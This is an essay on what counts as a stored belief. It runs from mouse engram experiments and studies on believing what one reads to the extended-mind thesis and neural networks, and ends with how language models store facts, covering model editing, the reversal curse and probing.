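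There are signs that ordinary forgetting can work like forgetting caused by drugs. Adult mice, like adult humans, remember little from infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, experimenters shocked 17-day-old mice and labelled the active cells. At 63 days, when mice have normally forgotten such early training, shining light on those cells made the mice freeze. Mice put through the same procedure without shocks did not freeze. Light also restored lost memories in mice with an early form of Alzheimer's disease, according to the review *Optogenetics*, and in mice that had forgotten another mouse after losing sleep, according to *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* found that when mice forget an object over two weeks without any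 drug or disease, their engram cells lose spines, much as the drugged mice's cells lacked them.

The basic finding seems secure. Another review, *Engram neurons*, says that researchers have replicated it in many brain regions and kinds of task, though it describes the retrieval as partial. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* cautions that light also changes how excitable the neighbouring cells are, so the labelled cells may not explain the whole effect. The mice that were never shocked reduce this concern, because the light presumably had similar side effects in them and they did not freeze.

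### What the mouse believes

A fear memory in a mouse is not clearly a belief. Someone with a phobia may freeze in front of a spider behind glass even though she knows it can't hurt her. If a mouse's brain merely links a chamber to fear, the mouse may have no representation of the chamber as dangerous, and such a link can't be true or false. Tonegawa's group also found that drugged mice stayed out of a zone where the light came on, which is more than a reflex. But the mice could have been avoiding an unpleasant feeling rather than a place they took to be dangerous.

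One of the 2015 experiments suggests that the silent trace stands for a particular place. The researchers let mice explore chamber A, labelled the active cells, and gave some of the mice the drug. Later, they shocked the mice elsewhere while using light to activate the cells for chamber A. Both the drugged and undrugged mice then froze in chamber A, where nothing bad had ever happened to them, but not in chamber B. So the trace had kept something specific to A, and the misplaced fear at least resembles a false belief.

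These experiments are informative whether or not mice have beliefs. If the salt-water mice do not believe that the training chamber is dangerous, neither do the drugged ones. If the salt-water mice do believe it, the drugged mice have much of what that belief depends on, yet they walk around the chamber as if it were harmless. In that case, they would have a stored token without the belief state.

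The drugged mice are a problem for Schwitzgebel's old definition of belief as the state of having a representation stored, because they are in that state. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) adds the condition that the believer can access the representation when it is relevant. The drugged mice fail this condition because they can't access the memory in the training chamber, where it is relevant.

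But Schwitzgebel also says that representationalists can treat a failure to retrieve something as only a failure of performance, as long as the believer could in principle retrieve it in some circumstances. On that standard, the drugged mice still believe that the chamber is dangerous, because they could retrieve the memory if someone shone a laser into the dentate gyrus. That standard is too generous, just as it would be too generous to call the house with the shut valve hot-water ready because a plumber could open the valve. A representationalist should require that the token be accessible in the believer's normal circumstances. "Normal" will have borderline cases, perhaps including the witness who remembers more when the police ask her to picture the scene.

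### Told that dogs are made of paper

A person can also store a representation and retrieve it easily without believing it. If somebody tells Kai that dogs are made of paper, Kai will probably remember the sentence for the rest of the day but will not treat it as true. The obvious description is that Kai has stored the content but does not use it as a belief. Mandelbaum disagrees. According to Schwitzgebel, he holds that anyone who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it, even after rejecting it as obviously false, because they have stored the representation and it has started to influence their thinking. They also believe that dogs are not made of paper.

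The idea that we believe whatever we understand goes back to Baruch Spinoza. René Descartes had held that we can understand an idea first and then decide whether to accept it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two views to two libraries. In the Cartesian library, the librarian reads each new book and puts a red tag on it if it is fiction and a blue tag if it is not, so a book without a tag is one that nobody has read yet. In the Spinozan library, the librarian tags only the fiction. This takes far fewer tags, but a new novel that she has not read yet looks the same as a work of fact.

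If the librarians always finish their work, the two libraries give the same answers, so we have to interrupt the librarians to tell the libraries apart. A Cartesian librarian interrupted before she has read *The War of the Worlds* will say she doesn't know what kind of book it is, while a Spinozan one will say it is non-fiction. So if people are Spinozan, interrupting them should make them mistake false claims for true ones, but not true claims for false ones.

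Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they would learn some words of Hopi. The words were nonsense, so the students could not use what they already knew. The students saw 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared for three seconds to show whether the sentence was correct. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after this word, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, they had to say which sentences had been true and which false.

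| | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences correctly identified | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences correctly identified | 55% | 35% |
| True sentences mistaken for false | 22% | 17% |
| False sentences mistaken for true | 21% | 33% |

The interruption did not harm the students' memory of the true sentences, but it made them worse at recognising the false ones, as Spinoza would predict. They were not guessing "true" when unsure. When Gilbert and colleagues asked about sentences the students had never seen, the students called 8% of them false and only 3% true.

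The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because each student had only two interrupted true sentences and two interrupted false ones to identify. Interruption significantly affected the number of correct answers (p = 0.028), but the rise in false sentences mistaken for true narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.067).

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone next tested whether people act on such information, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Marsh and Yang (2017) describe one study in which participants played the judge in robbery cases and read crime reports in which they knew some of the statements were false. Some participants also had to look out for the number 5 among digits crawling past. According to the online essay collection Read the Sequences, these distracted judges recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements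 excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when the false statements made it look worse. For judges who could concentrate, the averages were 6.03 and 7.03 years.

This is better evidence of belief than the twyrin study, because the distracted judges used the false information to make a decision. A Cartesian could still say that distraction made the judges lose track of which statements were false, and that people who lose track tend to assume a statement is true because most statements they encounter are true.

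Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that the nonsense words caused the original result. If a twyrin is not a doctor, it could be anything, so there is nothing to remember except the sentence with a "false" tag on it. But if it is false that George owns a television, we learn that George is unusual, and we can remember that instead. The researchers showed 20 students faces with statements about the people pictured, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", and sometimes interrupted them with a tone. They got the same result as Gilbert for statements that would tell us little if they were false. When a statement would tell us a lot if false, such as that a person's family loves her, the interruption made no difference to how well the students remembered that it was false.

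Their other experiment tested what people do with a claim before they know whether it is true. The students read, for example, that a man thinks things turn out for the best, and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters such as "optimist" was a word. They were faster when they knew the claim was true than when nobody had yet told them whether it was. If understanding a claim meant believing it, they should have been equally fast in both cases. The experiment had only 16 participants, and the speed of recognising a word is an indirect measure of belief, but the result is hard to reconcile with Spinoza's view.

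Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann also point out that most of the evidence for Gilbert's model comes from made-up facts. Nobody knows anything about twyrins, but everyone knows a lot about dogs, including that they bleed and don't dissolve in the rain. Mandelbaum's example, the claim that dogs are made of paper, is therefore very unlike the claims that produced Gilbert's results.

Even if Gilbert is right, his model doesn't support Mandelbaum's conclusion about somebody who has had time to reject the claim. In the Spinozan library, a novel stays on the shelf after the librarian has tagged it, but she no longer takes it for fact. On this model, Kai would briefly believe that dogs are made of paper, then stop believing it while still having the representation stored.

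Mandelbaum's case therefore depends on the rejected representation continuing to influence Kai's thinking. It may well do so, for example by making Kai quicker to recognise the word "origami" when it appears near a picture of a dog. But many things influence our thinking without being beliefs, such as novels and advertising jingles. Schwitzgebel objects to contradictory beliefs in general, for much the same reason as in Geraldine's case. If a man defends the equality of the sexes in debates but is surprised when a woman says something clever at a meeting, it adds nothing to say he believes both that women are as intelligent as men and that they are less intelligent. We might have reason to say the man has contradictory representations, but "representation is not belief".

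The objection is much stronger in the case of the paper dogs than in the case of the sexist. The sexist acts on both contents in important ways, so a representationalist can reasonably say that both have a belief-like role. Kai, however, does not act as if dogs were made of paper, since he would not hesitate to give one a bath.

### Frise's argument against stored beliefs

Mandelbaum thinks we have far more beliefs than we suppose, whereas Frise argues that, if representationalism is true, we have far fewer. He is interested in a problem about justification, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrates with a man who accepted something years ago on excellent evidence. The man (Frise names him Ichabod) has since forgotten the evidence but still accepts the claim whenever he thinks of it. At noon today he isn't thinking of it, and it is hard to say what in his mind could make his belief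 justified. Frise answers that, on one of the two main theories of belief, Ichabod has no belief at noon that needs justifying. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If someone believes that p while not thinking of it, she has a stored representation that p, and she stands in the belief relation to it.
2. Memory generally does not keep representations that match what we supposedly believe, and we do not stand in the belief relation to the representations it does keep.
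3. So people do not believe anything while they are not thinking of it.

Frise thinks the first premise follows from representationalism, but he does not accept it. He stays neutral between representationalism and dispositionalism. According to dispositionalism, Ichabod can have his belief at noon because of his dispositions. Frise defends the second premise, with separate arguments for its two halves.

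For the first half, Frise cites the view, which he says nearly all psychologists hold, that memory is more like a factory than a storehouse. When information enters memory, the mind discards most of it, extracts the gist, and combines this with what is already there. The memory changes further as it settles. The question and the situation also help determine what a person recalls. For instance, people who have just heard the name Hickock are more likely to give it as Buffalo Bill's surname, which was Cody. Frise concludes that a person has stored only the potential to produce a representation with the right content.

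This evidence doesn't clearly support his claim. Extracting the gist may change only the wording, so Kai's memory may have lost the word "hermaphrodites" but kept the belief's exact content. The evidence is stronger for experiences, such as a robbery seen from across the street, than for simple facts. Most people who know Buffalo Bill's surname get it right when nobody has just said "Hickock", so whatever they have stored must somehow favour "Cody".

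Frise grants that a few well-memorised facts may survive unchanged, but he thinks it would be odd if those were our only stored beliefs. A representationalist who distinguishes core beliefs from tacit ones shouldn't find it odd, since she already thinks that most of Cynthia's beliefs about her beer have no token of their own. A stored item may also have definite content even if what we get from it depends on the question. For example, a map represents the distances between all its landmarks, even though the distance someone reads off it depends on which two she asks about.

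The argument for the second half concerns what the mind does with a representation after retrieving it. Suppose Cynthia once imagined that there was beer in her fridge. Frise says that memory doesn't record where the information came from, so when she retrieves the representation, her mind has to work out whether it came from experience or imagination, using clues such as how detailed it is. Other processes then determine how confident she feels. The representation is ready to send her to the fridge only after these steps. So no stored representation is in the belief box, because none is ready to guide action by itself.

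Frise adds that if we relaxed this requirement, we would have to count everything Cynthia ever imagined as something she believes, because in some situation she might mistake any of it for a memory and act on it. But a representationalist can relax the requirement less than that, by saying that Cynthia stands in the belief relation to a representation if she would normally accept it on retrieving it. She would normally accept that there is beer in the fridge if she had put it there, and reject it if she had only imagined it. The belief relation was never supposed to depend on the token alone, and it can depend on how Cynthia would respond to the token while still holding when the token is in storage.

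The first premise is also doubtful, and representationalists who accept tacit beliefs already reject it. Frise replies that memory lets us produce new ideas that we don't yet believe, and that someone who counts the mere potential to represent something as representing it hardly differs from a dispositionalist. He is right about the second point, but anyone who accepts tacit beliefs has already conceded it, so his argument works only against representationalists who require a matching token for every standing belief. He acknowledges that Fodor required this only in central cases, in which a belief is actually part of a train of thought or causes action.

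Frise also offers representationalists a substitute for stored beliefs, which he calls "D-beliefs". While Kai is busy with other things, Kai D-believes that garden snails are hermaphrodites if three conditions hold: Kai is disposed to believe it, Kai is disposed to believe that Kai believed it before, and Kai is not disposed to think that Kai's latest attitude to it was something other than belief. A man dozing on a train who would form beliefs about the landscape if he opened his eyes does not have D-beliefs about it, because the landscape would be new to him.

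The conditions probably exclude too much. A two-year-old who knows that the biscuits are in the cupboard may have no opinions about her past beliefs, so while she plays in the garden she would not D-believe that they are there. Frise calls his conditions a first approximation, and he could perhaps require only that the information not seem new to the believer. With that change, a D-belief would be very close to what most people mean by a standing belief. Frise would then have shown at most that most of what we believe has no stored token with that content. Kai would still believe the snail fact all week, in the neutral sense of "believes".

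### Otto's notebook

Information can also be stored outside the head, as in an example from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's paper *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should also say that Otto believed it before he consulted his notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

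The entry in Otto's notebook is a token, some ink with a particular meaning, and not his belief state. If Otto copies everything into a new notebook and burns the old one, he has a new token but still believes the same thing. A stranger who finds the notebook on a bench has the token too, but may not believe any of it. At most, the entry helps to make it true that Otto is in the belief state, as a tenant helps to make it true that a woman is a landlord. Similar questions arise about the memory files that some AI agents write and later read.

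Clark and Chalmers can accept this, since their argument needs only the claim that Otto believes something partly because of what is in the notebook. They find the case convincing because Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote the entry because he had accepted it at the time, though they are less sure that this last feature is necessary. In the terms of the Field–Fodor analysis, these features describe the belief relation between Otto and the entry. They also explain why Otto doesn't believe everything in an encyclopedia that he owns and never opens. If he locked the notebook in a desk and lost the key, the entry would still be stored, but he would no longer stand in that relation to it.

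One objection is that until Otto opens the notebook, he believes only that the address is in it, and that he forms a belief about 53rd Street when he reads the entry. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, and that this would needlessly complicate the explanation of why she walks to 53rd Street. The cases are not quite alike, because Otto surely does have a belief about his notebook, which is why he reaches for it. But he could also already believe that the museum is on 53rd Street.

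Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that something does not become part of a person's mind merely because the person depends on it. They add that ink, unlike thought, has its meaning only by convention. If they are right, the entry in Otto's notebook is not a mental representation, and a representationalist who thinks belief requires one should deny that Otto has the belief. A dispositionalist would ignore the ink and ask how much Otto is like someone who believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. He will go there if he wants to see the exhibition, and he will be puzzled if he finds a car park. But if he visits a dentist on 54th Street, it won't occur to him that the museum is round the corner. He may be an in-between case, like Geraldine.

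Robert Rupert, another critic, argues that notebooks and human memory work too differently for psychologists to treat them as the same kind of thing. If Frise is right about memory, one large difference is that Inga's brain reworks what it takes in, while Otto's notebook keeps exactly what he wrote. Otto's entry would then be a better example of a stored representation than anything in Inga's head.

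## What could count as a stored token in a neural network

Otto's address is easy to find because it is a line of ink in a notebook. A language model that completes "Garden snails are" with "hermaphrodites" must also contain something that explains the completion, but it is much harder to say where this is or whether it is a single thing.

### Where a language model can hold information

A language model is a neural network, a large collection of simple numerical units with connections of different strengths between them. It takes in some text and computes what is likely to come next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe what happens when somebody enters "New Orleans is in". The model gives each word a list of numbers, and the lists pass through a long series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism known as attention moves information from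 earlier words to later ones, so the list for "in" comes to carry information about New Orleans. Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each word's list separately. The model computes the probability of each possible next word from the final list for the last word alone. "Louisiana" should come out as probable and "aardvark" as improbable. (Real models split text into pieces that are often shorter than words. Engineers call these pieces "tokens", but they are not stored tokens in the philosophical sense.)

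The numbers in these lists are activations. The weights are the lasting settings that determine how each layer transforms the lists it receives. During training, a program gives the model the beginning of a passage and adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. After training, the weights normally stay the same no matter how many people use the model. They are the reason a model that completed "New Orleans is in" correctly yesterday can do so again today.

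A model can also draw on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Suppose a woman mentions that her daughter's snail is called Gerald, and forty messages later she asks for the snail's name. The model can answer, although nothing in its training concerned Gerald, because her sentence is still in the context and attention can carry information from it. If she starts a new conversation, the sentence is no longer in the context, and as Herrmann and Levinstein note, the model begins each conversation in the same state. In some products, software saves a line such as "The user's daughter has a snail called Gerald" in a memory file and adds it to the context of later conversations.

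Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network's weights would encode its dispositional attitudes, such as standing beliefs, and its activations would encode its occurrent ones. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, had proposed much the same for neural networks in general. The comparison fits because a model that is processing nothing still has its weights, just as Kai still has the snail fact in memory while asleep. When someone asks the model about snails, the weights help produce activations that carry the relevant information, and these activations disappear once the processing ends.

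The comparison with standing belief is only partly right. Gerald's name can stay in the context for forty messages and then help determine an answer, much as a standing belief would, but it isn't in the weights. Kai's memory changed after one reading, whereas a conversation normally doesn't change a model's weights. In this respect the model is more like Otto, who has to write new things down. The weights also account for much besides facts, such as the model's grammar and ability to rhyme.

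Activations match occurrent beliefs imperfectly too. When a model processes "Suppose that garden snails had separate sexes", its activations presumably carry that content, and they may also carry the content of a lie told by a character in a novel. Having an occurrent belief involves treating its content as true, and the presence of a content in the activations doesn't show that the model does this.

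The line in the memory file is the clearest candidate for a stored token. It has definite content, and someone can delete it without changing any other line. But the woman may have been joking about the snail or inventing it for a story, so finding the line in the file doesn't show that the model believes it. With the weights, it isn't even obvious that any part of them is the token for a particular fact.

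### Two small networks

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks have no such part. They begin with the ordinary assumptions that we can gain or lose beliefs one at a time, that beliefs have contents, and that particular beliefs cause particular thoughts and actions. They call these assumptions together "propositional modularity".

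When Henry wakes from a nap, for example, he may have forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau, the detective from the *Pink Panther* films, knows that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train, but he believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We assume that there is normally a fact about which belief or beliefs he used, even if nobody knows it. Schwitzgebel's thesis of Specificity is very similar.

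Ramsey and colleagues then built Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Each proposition enters as a string of ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. An output close to 1 means "true" and one close to 0 means "false". The training set had ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

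If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights, plus five biases, which are numbers that the hidden units and the output unit add to their totals. The same 73 numbers must produce the right answer for all 16 propositions, so each number contributes to many answers in combination with many of the others. Ramsey and colleagues contrast this with an older kind of model, the semantic network, which has a separate node for each proposition it stores. A researcher can delete one node and leave the rest in place, or check which nodes were active when the model answered a question. In Network A, they say, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in a particular answer.

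Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way, on the same 16 propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and comparing the two networks didn't reveal any part that stored the added proposition. Both networks encode the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. They argue that these networks share no feature that network theory could use to group them, whereas ordinary psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine kind.

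They conclude that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They take no position on whether human memory does work like this.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Networks usually start training from random weights, and two that start from different weights can end up very different even if they learn the same propositions. So the widespread differences between A and B may have had little to do with the added proposition about fish eggs. Training Network A itself on that proposition and seeing what changed would have been more informative. Network A alone is better evidence, because it uses the same few numbers for all 16 propositions.

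### Looking for discrete items

Ramsey and colleagues discuss the suggestion that a network might store each proposition discretely in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. The sentence would be hard to find by inspecting the memory, but someone who understood the system could erase it and leave every other sentence intact. Ramsey and colleagues admit that discovering a hidden code like this would seriously undermine their argument, but they reply that critics have to show that one is likely.

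Other critics propose the activations of the hidden units. When "Dogs have fur" enters Network A, the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Treated as coordinates, these values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. The objection is that activation patterns don't last. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years, mostly without thinking about it. Network A has the pattern for a proposition only while that proposition is its input, and it can't have two patterns at once. This rules out activation patterns as the tokens behind standing beliefs, but they could still be temporary tokens.

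A disposition to produce a pattern does last, and a network can have many such dispositions at once. So perhaps the network's standing belief that dogs have fur is its disposition to produce the pattern for that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions are not separate causes, because they all depend on the same weights. If Clouseau's mind were such a network, we couldn't say that his disposition concerning the hotel had produced his conclusion while his disposition concerning the train had played no part. This is a good objection to treating a disposition as a discrete token, but it has less force against dispositionalists like Schwitzgebel, who don't expect beliefs to be discrete.

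Egan thinks the argument has a gap, because a network with no separable part for a proposition could still have a representation of it that is spread over many weights and has effects. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in producing the disease, although the complicated chemical structure that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She also mentions a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though it is spread across the network.

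Egan adds that people can't strictly lose beliefs one at a time. In her version, when Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can currently reach him by phone. Similarly, erasing one landmark from the woman's map of an island would affect several of her beliefs at once, and there may be no answer to which distance on the map guided her walk. Yet it would be strange to conclude that she has no beliefs about distances. At most, Ramsey and colleagues show that certain networks have no separate token for each proposition. To show that a creature with such a network for a memory believes nothing, they must also assume that believing a proposition requires a separate token for it.

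### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Large language models give researchers a chance to look for the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues thought nobody had reason to expect. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find out where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stored particular facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

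1. In the clean run, the researchers enter the sentence and record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle", so the model probably no longer predicts "Seattle".
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activation for one word at one layer, and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

They repeated the third run for different words and layers. If restoring one activation recovers much of the answer's probability, that activation must carry information that matters to the answer. Averaged across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation for the last part of the subject's name (here "Needle") at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs rather than attention. Meng and colleagues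 proposed that MLPs in the middle layers receive input that identifies the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

To test this, they wrote a new fact into the weights of a single MLP, using a method they called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats a table of weights, *W*, as a memory that turns a "key" *k* into a "value" *v*, where both are lists of numbers. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key for the Space Needle, which it finds by averaging the relevant activations over several texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value that would make the model predict "Paris", while changing as little as possible what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces *W* with

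*W*′ = *W* + *ab*ᵀ, where *a* = (*v* − *Wk*) / (*b*ᵀ*k*).

The list *b* depends on the key and on how keys usually vary, which limits how much the edit disturbs other facts. If we multiply *W*′ by *k*, the two *Wk* terms cancel and leave *v*, so the Space Needle's key now retrieves the value for Paris. On a standard test with 10,000 edits, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

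The term *ab*ᵀ is a table the same size as *W*, and each number in it is a number from *a* times a number from *b*. The edit can therefore change nearly every weight in *W* slightly while adding only one pairing of a subject with a fact. Egan had in mind this sort of representation, which someone can add on its own even though it is spread over many weights. But the edit doesn't show that training had stored "Seattle" in the same way.

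The edited fact is also less like a human belief than the 99.8% suggests. Chalmers reports that when researchers use this method to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Edits also seem to depend on words as well as their meanings, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

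In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether causal tracing finds the best place to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the layers that seemed to hold it, then used ROME to edit it at various layers. Tracing placed many facts outside the early and middle layers that researchers usually edited, but editing the early and middle layers still worked. At layer 6, editing was slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

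One reason may be that success varied little between layers, because ROME achieved on average over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But they found much the same with other models and editing methods. They also tried a form of editing that resembled causal tracing, in which the edit had to recover the true answer after noise was added to the subject. Tracing then predicted success to some extent, though always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better.

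Their result is less puzzling if we distinguish finding a token from controlling what depends on it. A plumber can make a kitchen tap run cold by working on the tank, on a pipe or under the sink, so success under the sink doesn't show that the hot water was stored there. Causal tracing and ROME also act on different things. Tracing restores activations, which shows where information about Seattle passes during one run, while ROME changes weights. Neither shows that a particular set of weights was the model's token for the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

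### Facts that work in one direction

The Eiffel Tower example resembles a more general failure. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to produce "B is A", which they called the "reversal curse". They tested this partly with sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". A model can learn to complete that sentence and still be unable to name the director when given the film's title.

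The shorthand can mislead because "A is B" doesn't always imply "B is A". For example, garden snails are hermaphrodites, but not all hermaphrodites are garden snails. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by a relation and its proper inverse, such as "directed" and "was directed by".

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested whether the reversal curse disappears with fill-in training, which hides part of a sentence and trains the model to recover it. They gave the models many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible. For the test facts, they included only the forward direction in training and then asked for the reverse. With ordinary next-word training, accuracy was close to zero.

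| Test sentences | Ordinary training | Fill-in training, next-word model | Fill-in training, model that reads both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | About 0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | About 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% |
| Invented celebrities | About 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% |

When fill-in training never hid the first item in a sentence, such as Daphne Barrington's name, accuracy on the reverse question fell to zero in all three tests. The models apparently learned to name the director when given the film only if training sometimes made them predict the director.

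Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' activations for a fact and its reverse. If both depended on one representation, we would expect the activations to be unusually similar, but they were far apart. A simple classifier found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse, and in the next-word model, the step looked just like a step to an unrelated fact. The results suggest that the models had learned two separate entries, although these methods could have missed a more complicated link between them.

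*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes reversal failures to the left-to-right order in which most language models process text, rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations. When training included both orders, its models did almost equally well in both directions.

So ordinary training still produced the curse in experiments published in 2026. But the next-word model that Coda-Forno and colleagues used for the celebrities was Gemma-3 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, and they did not test the largest current models. A large model may also do well on familiar facts because its training text gives them in both orders, so only new facts would make a fair test. The weakness seems to affect what models learn in their weights. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that models use information much more flexibly when it is in the context, so a model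 that can't name the film's director from its weights alone may do so easily if the sentence about Daphne Barrington is in its context.

The reversal curse may be a failure to access a stored proposition, somewhat like the drugged mice's failure to recall the shocks in the training chamber, rather than a sign that the weights store only a habit of following one phrase with another. On most views, "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "the film was directed by Daphne Barrington" express the same proposition, so anything that represents one represents the other. But a stored proposition can be hard to retrieve. A printed phone book lists each subscriber's number, but because it is ordered by name, it is nearly useless to someone who has a number and wants the name.

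On either interpretation, whatever ordinary training stores can be used in fewer ways than Kai's snail fact, so a representationalist has reason to doubt that it fully plays the role of a belief. If fill-in training creates a separate entry for each direction, the model has two tokens of one proposition, much as Kai might have two copies of the snail fact.

### What a probe can show

Researchers use causal tracing to look for the activations that matter to a given answer, whereas they use a probe to try to read a particular piece of information from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain probing with the example of grammatical number. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a model has to depend in some way on "keys" being plural, even though the nearest noun is singular.

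To build the probe, researchers run many sentences through the model and record the activations at one layer. They label each recording "singular" or "plural" according to the subject of the sentence, then train a simple classifier on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. The classifier typically multiplies each activation by a separate number, adds up the results, and counts a total above some threshold as plural. The probe has no access to the sentences, so if it does well on the test recordings, the activations must contain information about grammatical number.

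A probe's success shows that researchers can extract information from a model, but not that the model uses it. A neighbour may be able to tell from the steam outside whether a family's boiler is on, but nothing in the house depends on the steam. Similarly, a probe may detect a by-product of the model's work that has no effect on its output. To count as a representation, what the probe detects has to make a difference to the system that contains it.

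Researchers therefore change a model's activations to test whether it uses the information in them. According to Millière and Buckner, when experimenters erased information about grammatical number, the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using that information. They also describe a test for misrepresentation. Suppose the model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and the probe reads "plural" from its activations. If researchers shift the activations until the probe reads "singular" and the model then produces the right verb, the original activations probably misrepresented the subject.

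Probes have also recovered the positions of pieces in the board game Othello from a network trained only on lists of moves. When researchers altered the activations so that the probe's output for a square changed from black to white, the network's moves suited the altered board. This is better evidence of a representation than decoding alone, because the network's behaviour changed as we would expect if the activations had the supposed content. Tests for whether a model represents a sentence as *true* face further difficulties.

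Even a probe that passes these tests usually finds only a temporary token, because it reads activations and not weights. Chalmers describes a probe that can decode from a model's activations that Greg lives in Italy, after the model has processed a short text that says so. The probe can succeed even if the model has no lasting token about this Greg. If someone deletes the text and starts again, the weights are unchanged, but the activations no longer contain anything about Greg.

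## When a language model's internal representation counts as a belief

If someone asks a language model for the capital of France, it will almost certainly answer "Paris", but Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, think it is too simple to infer from this that the model knows, and therefore believes, that Paris is the capital. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, because they carry information, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. A model could likewise contain the information that Paris is the capital of France without any of its internal states being a state of believing it.

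Hofweber and colleagues assume that a model's internal states represent the world, though many people doubt that they represent anything. They then ask what else a representation needs to be a belief.

### Truth as the standard of belief

They answer that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If a man believes that he is the head chef at a French restaurant and he isn't, his belief is defective for that reason alone, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen. If he only imagined that he was the head chef, his imagining wouldn't be defective just because he isn't. Philosophers often summarise this by saying that belief aims at truth.

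In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text, so its internal states are supposed to help it do that. Suppose most people who write about goldfish repeat the myth that a goldfish forgets everything after three seconds. A state that represented the myth as fact would help the model predict what people write, so it would meet the standard of pre-training despite being false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training generally has no beliefs, even if it has a detailed and largely correct picture of the world.

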